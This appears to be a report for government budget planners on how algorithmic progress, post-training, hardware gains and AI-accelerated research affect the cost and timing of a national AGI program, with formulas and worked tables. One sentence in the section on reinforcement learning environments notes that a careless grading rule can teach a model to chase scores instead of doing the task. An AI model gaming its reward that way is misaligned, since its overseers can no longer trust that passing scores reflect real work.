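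This is the best public evidence of a recurring gain, but it covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers or from training on stronger models' output, which a program at the frontier could not copy. The result is also in ECI points, so converting 6.9 points into a multiple of computation requires knowing how many points a tenfold increase in computation adds. The Llama-based estimates of that value vary enough to move a rate from 4x to 20x.

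### A jump or a trend

Budget planners have to distinguish one-time gains from recurring ones. If reasoning training cuts the pretraining needed to reach a target by a factor of 10 in the first year and never improves again, its contribution after five years is still 10x. A post-training gain of 3x a year would contribute 3^5, or 243x, over the same period, and would overtake the one-time gain after about two years.

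| Years | One-time 10x | Recurring 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 3x |
| 2 | 10x | 9x |
| 3 | 10x | 27x |
| 4 | 10x | 81x |
| 5 | 10x | 243x |

A one-time 10x gain spread over five years amounts to only 1.6x a year. The 10x from early reasoning models arrived within months, but entering it as an annual rate would wrongly cut the requirement by a factor of 100,000 over five years.

AI capabilities so far seem to have jumped with the arrival of reasoning models and then improved faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to earlier models and checking how well it predicted later ones. On three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the best fit was separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two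 to three times as fast.

Developers spent more on reinforcement learning and let models think for longer during the same months, so some of the steeper slope reflects computation they bought, and it does not mean that the post-training rate is two to three times as high. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A cautious planner would treat the jump as a gain already made and test the budget with a modest recurring gain and with none.

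### Combining the parts

Independent gains multiply. If better pretraining cuts the computation a target needs by 3x a year, and better post-training cuts it by another 3x, the requirement falls 9x a year. A target that needs 9 × 10^27 FLOP with this year's methods would need 10^27 next year. With a one-time gain as well, the full expression after t years is:

effective compute = physical computation × (pretraining rate)^t × (post-training rate)^t × one-time gain

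Multiplying the gains gives only an approximation, because they are seldom fully independent. In the MIT ablations, changes to pretraining were worth much less together than their separate gains implied. With post-training, multiplying can overstate or understate the combined gain. Two techniques may fix the same weakness, so the second adds little. But step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more than small ones, and Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A 10x gain that developers found on one size of model could therefore be larger or smaller on the next.

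The more expensive error is to count post-training twice. Researchers who compare finished models' benchmark scores with training computation have already captured some of its effect, because the scores come from models after post-training. Multiplying the Rosetta Stone paper's 6x by 3x gives 18x a year. If 6x was right, a program that planned on 18x would after two years have bought a ninth of the computation it needed. Whether to add a factor depends on how the researchers obtained the rate:

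| Type of study | Examples | Post-training already included? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss of released models | The 2024 baseline, 2.8x | No | Multiply by a separate post-training factor |
| Controlled pretraining experiments | The MIT ablations; the NanoGPT speedrun | No | Multiply by a separate post-training factor |
| Benchmark scores or time horizons of finished models | The Rosetta Stone paper; Whitfill and colleagues; MIRI | Partly | Add no factor; use a wider range |
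| Expert judgement about all training | Ho's 10x | Yes | Add no factor |
| Gain from one technique | Davidson and colleagues; the 10x for reasoning | It measures only post-training | Multiply once, if the starting models lack the technique |

Anthropic's footnote follows the rule, since its 2.8x covers only pretraining. Multiplying that by the informal 3x gives 8.4x a year for algorithms, close to the 10x that Ho guessed for all training. Both numbers rest largely on judgement, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

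The entry "partly" needs care because studies of finished models include few or no reasoning models, so they may miss much of the recent improvement. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out, so a planner could reasonably multiply their result once by a gain from reasoning, but not by an annual rate for all post-training. The same studies count mostly pretraining computation. When a company spends heavily on reinforcement learning, its model's score rises while the recorded computation barely changes, and the researchers attribute the difference to algorithms. A program that uses such a rate still has to pay for reinforcement learning and needs a separate budget line for it.

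A budget can also count a one-time gain twice if the starting estimate already includes it. If experts judge in 2026 that AGI would take 10^29 FLOP with current methods, their estimate presumably assumes reasoning training. Dividing it by 10 to account for reasoning would then leave the program with a tenth of the computation it needs. The division is correct only if the estimate is based on older models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o.

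### What post-training costs

In the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Reasoning training also took little computation at first. Epoch AI thought the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more computation than the models they started from, a small increase for a 10x gain.

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds more to the training bill than the last. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that the company had increased both reinforcement learning computation and the model's reasoning during use by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving. If a developer's reinforcement learning begins at 2% of pretraining computation, raising it tenfold, to 20%, adds about 18% to the total training bill. Another tenfold increase takes it to twice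 the pretraining computation and makes the total bill 2.5 times as large. Part of the first jump in capability therefore came from inexpensive scaling that no program can repeat. Better reinforcement learning algorithms could offset some of the cost, and Epoch AI points to work by Khatri and colleagues in which such improvements changed the slope of the training curves. The value of these improvements would then depend, as with the Transformer, on how much computation a program could afford.

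Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to grade the result. A programming environment might contain faulty software and tests that the repaired version must pass. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, according to 机器之心, and a careless grading rule in even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

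Algorithmic progress does not reduce these bills, because it reduces the computation needed, and much of the money goes to the people who write and check the tasks. Faster post-training progress may even require more spending on environments. A government would probably have to pay for more of this work itself in fields where it wants abilities that commercial customers do not, since suppliers have less reason to build those tasks.

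Such costs can be large even when the final training run uses little compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. At the rental prices used earlier, that is at most about $210 million per model. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to algorithmic progress, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

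The last cost comes from using the model. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, as it did without. Even without extended thinking, it produced two to three times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the total increase was roughly 20x to 60x. If the price per token stayed the same, each answer would cost 20 to 60 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 5x to 10x a year, a rate that would cancel the increase in 1.3 to 2.5 years. By then, the best models might use even more tokens per answer.

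Longer answers also make reinforcement learning more expensive and the target less definite. A model that matches a human expert after an hour of computing on each question may fall well short with a minute. A fixed-target program should therefore state how much computation its AGI may use per task. Without such a limit, the program could meet its target with a cheaper training run by accepting higher operating costs, which the training budget doesn't include.

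## How the rate compounds over five and ten years

Once a government has set its target, it can estimate the cost of the final training run in any later year from today's cost, the annual rate of algorithmic progress and the rate of hardware improvement. Both rates compound, so a small error in either causes an error in the estimated cost that grows with each year projected.

### The cost of a fixed target

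Suppose the target needs R FLOP with today's algorithms, and a dollar buys P FLOP. The run would cost C(0) = R / P today. If g is the annual rate of algorithmic progress, the requirement after T years is R / g^T. If hardware price-performance grows by a factor h each year, a dollar then buys P × h^T. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost in year T:

C(T) = C(0) / (g^T × h^T)

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could automate the economy, prices effective compute in the same way. It also separates software progress from hardware progress, which the formula combines. Better software improves every chip a program already owns, but better hardware helps only with chips it has yet to buy. A program that trains in year five on chips it bought in year three therefore gets five years of algorithmic progress but only three years of hardware progress. If h is 1.3, its run costs 1.69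 times what the formula gives.

Taking logarithms shows how an error in g spreads:

ln C(T) = ln C(0) − T × ln g − T × ln h

A 1% rise in g cuts the cost of a run in year T by about T%. If g is 3.03 instead of 3, the run is about 5% cheaper after five years and a little under 10% cheaper after ten. Published estimates of g differ by far more than 1%. A planner who assumes g is 4 when it is actually 3 will set aside less than a quarter of the money needed for a run in year five, and about an eighteenth for one in year ten.

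The table uses an invented example of a run that would cost $10 trillion today, with Berg and Ho's hardware rate of 1.3x. The three algorithmic rates are roughly what small controlled experiments imply (1.6x), the usual baseline from released models (3x) and Anson Ho's guess for all training, including post-training (10x).

| Annual rate | Cost today | Cost after five years | Cost after ten years |
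|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | $10 trillion | $257 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 3x | $10 trillion | $11 billion | $12 million |
| 10x | $10 trillion | $27 million | $73 |

The highest and lowest costs differ by a factor of about 9,500 after five years and 91 million after ten. The hardware rate matters much less. If Epoch AI's recent figure of 1.49x held throughout, every cost would be about half as large after five years and a quarter as large after ten.

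### Why the $73 figure is impossible to believe

At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, $10 trillion pays for roughly 5 × 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP. A run that large may be impossible today at any price, because delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, according to work cited in *GATE*. Ten years of algorithmic progress at 10x per year would divide the requirement by ten billion, to 10^21 FLOP or less. OpenAI used over 300 times that much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. In 2026, the nanochat project spent $73 to match GPT-2.

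Ajeya Cotra, who published a well-known forecast of AGI in 2020, estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. The $73 system would have to match people across nearly all cognitive work after a thousandth of that computation. If algorithms could become as efficient as the brain but no better, they could improve by about seven orders of magnitude in this example, and progress at 10x a year would reach that limit in seven years.

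Epoch AI's *GATE* caps software efficiency at a multiple of its level at the start of 2025. The default cap is 10^4 in the paper's table of parameters and 10^5 in its text, and users can choose anything from 50 to 10^8. Progress of 10x a year would reach the table's default in four years and the top of the range in eight. Ten years at 3x a year would give a gain of 59,000x, which is between the two defaults.

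The ceiling is weak evidence by itself. The team calls it highly speculative, and two of the three arguments for it allow for larger gains. According to one, an image classifier could in principle need ten orders of magnitude less computation than a leading model used. The other is based on the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between Cotra's figure for the brain and an estimate of 10^36 FLOP for AGI. But the example starts from a much lower requirement than 10^36, so it has less room for improvement. Even if a rate of 10x is right for the next year or two, it could be useless for a ten-year forecast.

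### Completion dates

A government may instead fix the budget, B, and ask when it will be enough. Setting C(T) equal to B and solving for T gives:

T = ln(C(0) / B) / ln(g × h)

With a budget of $10 billion, the cost in the example has to fall by a factor of 1,000.

| Annual rate | Fall in cost each year (g × h) | Orders of magnitude a year | Years until $10 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 2.08x | 0.32 | 9.4 |
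| 3x | 3.9x | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| 10x | 13x | 1.11 | 2.7 |

The dates differ by a factor of only 3.5. The cost has to fall three orders of magnitude in every case, and the number of years this takes is three divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. By year ten, by contrast, the cost has fallen by a factor of 10 raised to ten times the yearly gain, so moderate differences in speed produce enormous differences in cost. Raising g from 3 to 3.03 makes the year-ten run almost 10% cheaper but brings the $10 billion date forward by only two weeks.

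Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x brings the date forward by 2.4 years, but lowering it from 3x to 1.6x delays the date by 4.4 years. Applying Whitfill's ninefold correction to the whole 2024 baseline would give a rate of 1.1x and a wait of 19 years. With no algorithmic progress, the wait would be 26 years.

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, shows how an AGI date can move with the assumed rate of progress. The forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed was about 1.3x a year and Epoch AI later estimated at 3x. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7x. When John Crox put those figures into Davidson's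 version, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The date formula gives much the same answer. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance at twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6x and 12 years at 10.7x. A ten-year error in the date therefore corresponds to a roughly 300,000-fold error in the effective compute available by 2032. The 2030 date is a forecast that depends on a 3x rate, which could be wrong.

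The starting estimate matters less when progress is fast. If the run in the example would actually cost $100 trillion today, the date when its cost falls to $10 billion slips by 3.1 years at 1.6x, 1.7 years at 3x and 11 months at 10x. Raising the budget tenfold, to $100 billion, would let the run happen earlier by the same amounts. A government that expects slow progress would therefore expect extra money to save more time.

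Some of that time may be lost to construction. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. Renting up to $30 million of computing involves almost no delay. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, one costing $10–30 billion takes two to three, and investments of around $300 billion need new chip factories, which take four to five. At 10x a year, spending the extra $90 billion could save 11 months but add a 12-month construction delay, unless the program placed its orders early.

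The assumed rate also determines when the government has to commit its money. For a run in year five, a planner who assumes 1.6x must order the computing almost immediately, because $257 billion of it requires new factories. At 3x the decision can wait until about year two or three, and at 10x the program can rent chips shortly before it needs them. Real deadlines would be earlier, because Epoch AI's figures are for all the computing a developer owns, which costs more than a single run on it. Builders can sometimes move faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days.

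### From the final run to a program budget

Nobody could run an AGI program for $27 million, even if the final run cost that little. OpenAI's 2024 spending gives an idea of the other computing costs. Epoch AI, working from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, estimated that the company spent $3 billion on computing for training, $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI combined training and research into a single $5 billion figure because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI separates them. Only about a tenth of that $5 billion went to final runs of released models, and most of that tenth probably went to GPT-4.5.

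The research figure is partly a guess, because the reported $1 billion was spread over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed two. If it was spread over three, the share for final runs would fall from 10% to about 8%, so the guess has little effect. The investor documents also dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter.

Better algorithms also make each experiment cheaper, but a developer can respond by running more or larger experiments. OpenAI's spending is consistent with that. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Large experiments may also be necessary. A University of Chicago group writing for Epoch AI reviewed past innovations, ran some small tests, and found that the biggest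 advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

A program that follows others might need fewer experiments because it can learn from what worked. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the accounts of the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops by almost half when its Hailuo models are excluded, though the reduced figure is a lower bound. A government should not assume on this evidence that following others will reduce its budget.

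Buildings and power have a fixed relation to the size of the run, unlike staff and training data, but the government has to order them early. Berg and Ho calculate that their largest national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that the generating capacity might cost $8 billion. Past power plants above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, although the government could probably speed this up. If algorithms improved faster than expected after the order, the program would own power stations it no longer needed for the run.

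To see what these costs do to the example, suppose the program has a fixed floor of $8 billion a year:

- $4.5 billion for experiments and other research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024
- $1.5 billion for 3,000 staff at $500,000 each, close to the European plan
- $1 billion for data
- $1 billion for buildings and power

The last two amounts are invented, and the first is small by 2026 standards. The table compares this floor with a common shortcut, which is to multiply the cost of final runs by ten on the assumption that they always take 10% of research computing.

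| Annual rate | Year of final run | Final run alone | Ten times the final run | Final run plus floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 5 | $257 billion | $2.6 trillion | $297 billion |
| 3x | 5 | $11 billion | $111 billion | $51 billion |
| 10x | 5 | $27 million | $269 million | $40 billion |
| 1.6x | 10 | $6.6 billion | $66 billion | $87 billion |
| 3x | 10 | $12 million | $123 million | $80 billion |
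| 10x | 10 | $73 | $725 | $80 billion |

The shortcut fails for fast rates because it shrinks the research program's budget along with the run's, to $725 in the worst case. With the floor, the five-year totals differ by a factor of about seven instead of 9,500, and the ten-year totals differ by 8%.

The floor also puts a limit on how long it pays to wait. At 3x a year, delaying the run from year five to year ten saves $11 billion on the run and adds $40 billion in other costs. For an annual floor F, the total cost is F × T + C(T), which is lowest when:

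C(T) × ln(g × h) = F

The left side is the annual saving from waiting, and the right side is the cost of keeping the program going for a year. Solving for the date gives 9.3 years at 1.6x, 5.5 years at 3x and 3.1 years at 10x. The cheapest programs at those rates cost $85 billion, $50 billion and $28 billion respectively, so even this wide range of g changes the total only threefold.

These totals assume that the planner knows the rate. Suppose the government expects 10x and plans to finish in 3.1 years for $28 billion, but gets 3x. After 3.1 years, the run costs $138 billion instead of the expected $3 billion. A program with a fixed target can still recover if the government can continue for another 2.3 years and spend another $21 billion, bringing the total to about $50 billion.

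The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing algorithmic progress. That is reasonable for a program that relies on other people's published methods, but somebody has to pay for the research. In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency S depends on annual research spending I, with θ a constant:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14

With these default exponents, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%, while each tenfold gain in efficiency roughly halves the rate of further gains. To keep the rate steady through one tenfold gain, spending would have to rise about 190-fold. The exponents come largely from data on Stockfish, a chess program, so the 190-fold figure could be badly wrong. Still, a program that expects to make fast progress itself needs a higher floor on research spending than one that expects to copy it from others, and that floor may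 have to rise every year.

### Does faster progress raise or lower spending?

A parity program aims to keep up with the leading companies, so its cost depends on how much they spend. Because those companies may respond to better algorithms by spending more, planners cannot divide the program's costs by g^T.

In its 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Epoch AI bases this argument on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when it becomes cheaper than the alternatives. If σ is above 1, buyers shift so much money to cheaper AI from other things, such as wages, that total spending on AI rises; if σ is below 1, spending falls. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, a fall in its price by a factor p multiplies spending by roughly p^(σ−1).

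Suppose the leading company spends $10 billion this year and the price of effective compute falls by 1.3 × g each year. Its annual spending after five years would be:

| Annual rate | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | $1.6 billion | $10 billion | $62 billion |
| 3x | $330 million | $10 billion | $300 billion |
| 10x | $16 million | $10 billion | $6 trillion |

The same rise in g can make parity far cheaper or far more expensive, depending on σ. The corner figures are not forecasts, because at $6 trillion a year AI would no longer be a small part of the economy and the approximation would fail. A chip shortage might stop the growth before then.

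The case for a high σ is that AI can replace labour. Epoch AI notes that American workers receive about 60% of GDP, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6%. If AI systems could do the same work, businesses might spend up to a hundred times as much on computing as they do now. The essay does not rely on the Jevons paradox, which many commentators invoked after DeepSeek's success. The paradox is that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. This has often happened with water, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money, so the paradox is not a general rule that can be applied to AI.

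A single g combines kinds of progress that affect the budget differently. DeepSeek's changes to its model design should also improve very large models, which gives the leaders a reason to train them. Distillation mostly makes it cheaper for others to catch up, without making the frontier more expensive.

Epoch AI's simulations with GATE point towards much higher spending. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The figure is so high because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and automation could capture much of that. Allowing for research benefits that leak to competitors barely changed the result, but adding investors' doubts about how much work AI could automate lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

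Nobody invested close to that in 2025. Potlogea and Ho could not determine why and acknowledge that the model may be badly specified. Epoch AI calls an allocation of 20% of world output unrealistic and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions. The calculation is also for a planner who maximises the whole world's welfare, whereas a parity program has to match companies that compete for profit. A high optimal investment also does not establish that optimal investment rises with g. Testing that would require running the model at several rates of software progress.

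The opposing case is ordinary computing, whose share of the American economy stopped rising after 2000. This happened even though the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, by the economist William Nordhaus's estimate. Epoch AI compares this with mobile phones, since a second phone adds little for someone who already has one. If AI stalled at the level of useful chatbots, demand for it could level off in the same way, and a method that halved the computation needed would mostly halve the bill.

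Investors might also hold back while AI is still improving. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they would expand in steps of about tenfold and wait to see the returns from each, so longer construction times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. OpenAI's computing was growing 2.2x a year at the time. So far the company's budget has not shown this slowdown, and Epoch AI reports that it roughly tripled for 2026. World chip production may still limit growth, however good the algorithms are.

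A government can also avoid much of the problem by accepting a short delay. If the leader's run costs $10 billion, a program with access to the same methods could match that model a year later for $4.8 billion at 1.6x, $2.6 billion at 3x or $770 million at 10x. Faster progress makes the delayed run cheaper relative to the leader's, even if it also raises the leader's bill.

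## What happens if the rate changes during the program

A constant annual rate is a simplification. Researchers may find better methods much faster in a program's fourth year than in its first, or much more slowly. A planner can allow for this by giving each year its own rate, g₁ for year one, g₂ for year two and so on, and multiplying them:

total efficiency gain = g₁ × g₂ × ... × g_T

Algorithmic progress of 3x a year compounds to 3^5, or 243x, over five years. In the table, the rate changes after two years. The table shows how each five-year total affects the cost of a run that would cost $10 trillion today, assuming hardware also improves 1.3x a year.

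| Yearly rates | Total gain after five years | Equivalent constant rate | Cost of the run in year five | Years until $10 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x throughout | 243x | 3x | $11 billion | 5.1 |
| 3x for two years, then 9x | 6,561x | 5.8x | $410 million | 3.7 |
| 3x for two years, then 1.6x | 37x | 2.1x | $73 billion | 7.7 |

The equivalent constant rate is the fifth root of the total five-year gain. An ordinary average of the yearly rates is too high. For yearly rates of 3x, 3x, 9x, 9x and 9x, the average is 6.6x, and five years at 6.6x would give about 12,500x, nearly twice the true total.

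The order of the years affects how early the program could finish, but not the total. By the end of year three, efficiency would have risen 729x if the three fast years came first, but only 81x if they came last.

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress squares the annual rate. It turns 3x per year into 9x, because one year at 9x brings as much progress as two years at 3x. Most of the recent evidence for acceleration is given as a multiple of pace, and "twice as fast" is easy to misread as a change from 3x to 6x.

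### Faster gains at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

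The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

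Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The redacted evidence may well make a stronger case than the public evidence. But METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so an outside planner should not treat it as proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

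A jump and a faster pace could also have happened together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the rest quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model's help with research to show up. These are one forum user's fits to a handful of noisy points, but they show how much the estimated pace depends on the choice of line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a reason to expect a jump. Leaked information describes Mythos as part of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it may have used more computation than the trend would predict. In that case, later models could fall back towards a slower pace.

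### From scores to an algorithmic rate

A planner cannot use 1.9 as the rate of algorithmic progress in a budget, or simply raise 3x to the power 1.9, because capability scores also rise with physical computation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. If computation kept growing at its old rate, better methods must have supplied all of the extra progress, and the pace of algorithmic progress must have more than doubled.

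Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the pace of capability progress this way. If they were improving 3x a year, they would have to improve about 16x to 27x a year (3^2.5 to 3^3).

The calculation is short. Let c be the annual growth of training computation, g the old algorithmic rate and s the multiple by which scores have sped up. If every point on the scale takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, then:

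new algorithmic rate = (c × g)^s / c

The table uses Epoch AI's 5x for c and the usual 3x for g.

| METR's estimate | Pace (s) | Implied algorithmic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 3.9x a year |
| All developers | 1.4 | 8.9x |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 12x |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 34x |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 390x |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 510x |

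The estimate of 34x a year is a poor basis for a budget. At that rate, algorithmic progress would pass the 10,000-fold ceiling in GATE's table of parameters in about two and a half years. Using dprkay's slope of 1.63 instead of 1.9 lowers the estimate to about 17x. The formula also counts anything else that raises scores as algorithmic progress, including more reinforcement learning and longer answers.

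The starting rate of 3x is also doubtful. It comes from models released up to 2023, while METR's comparison period begins in March 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that developers turned to reasoning models. So the "historical" pace in METR's comparison was already fast, and 3x may be too low for it. With Ho's 10x as the starting rate, the same formula gives about 340x a year. Because switching between two credible starting rates changes the result from 34x to 340x, planners can't use it to set a budget. A cautious planner might still use 9x to test the fast case, which matches the all-developer figure, though only with these inputs.

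### Falling loss at OpenAI

The rate at which OpenAI's pretraining loss fell changed even more sharply. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which was 0.028, took 15 months at the old pace and takes about nine weeks at the new one.

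The multiple of seven is high in large part because OpenAI's loss had barely fallen before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. With the earlier slope so close to zero, a small change in its estimate changes the ratio a lot. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on the fit. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

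Loss falls when a developer trains a larger model on more data, even with unchanged algorithms. To get an algorithmic rate from OpenAI's figures, a researcher would need to know how much computation each model used and how much a tenfold increase in computation lowers loss on this test. OpenAI has published neither. Multiplying 3x by seven to get 21x a year, or raising 3 to the seventh power to get about 2,200x, does not give a meaningful rate.

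The break has a simple explanation that doesn't require a sudden burst of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated work at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, long enough for another large training run.

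If gw is right, the gain should be spread over the whole period in which OpenAI did the work. Over the two years before February 2026 and the nine months after, the average fall is about 0.059 a year, or 2.7 times the old slope instead of seven times. Some of the remaining excess over the old slope would come from extra computation, because a company that had missed two years of growth at 5x a year would have a 25-fold increase to catch up on.

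Measurement could also account for part of the break. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and a loss per piece that isn't corrected for length would understate the progress made up to then. This would make the early line too flat, but it could not produce a sudden fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI itself says the test set is small.

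The broad capability measures also don't support a sevenfold change. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at the same time. METR built that index from its tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present those tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In a later note, three of the same researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning better can gain on benchmarks while its loss barely moves, and the reverse can happen when pretraining improves. METR calls this a possible explanation and says its notes receive less review than its reports.

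### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The cause of a faster pace matters to a budget because it affects how long that pace will last and who gets it. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration is due to AI systems doing research work. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Under the most aggressive version of their forecasting model less than three months earlier, that outcome had less than a 4% chance of occurring by November 2026.

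Cotra estimates how much AI would have to raise researchers' productivity to have this effect. Suppose that staff time and computing for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing for experiments, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would require four to nine times as much effective labour. Later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones, so Cotra estimates that the labour required today is perhaps ten times as much.

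Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about twelve times, which fits surprisingly well. But people are not good at estimating their own productivity, and other measures have obvious faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

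**Research computing.** The weak point in Cotra's calculation is the assumption about experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. The model he uses is:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times. If the company also quadruples its research computing, progress speeds up fourfold. This account attributes 55% of the combined gain to AI and 45% to research computing. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research computing, leaving 20% unexplained.

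METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which leaves this possibility open. One of the Anthropic researchers interviewed said that ideas and computing were now the only bottlenecks. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from the company's incentives rather than measuring them, and his result assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which is probably wrong because chips were scarce in 2026. For the 80% to hold, however, cost would have to rise steeply, by about 2.5 times for every doubling of research computing.

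An economist might find this the most useful of the rival accounts for a budget office because it implies a need to spend more on computing. A government that gave its researchers the best AI tools but held their computing fixed would get about half the speed-up in the example above.

**Reinforcement learning.** The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The frontier's pace has not doubled twice, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI after its own similar speed-up. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's later speed-up could therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning.

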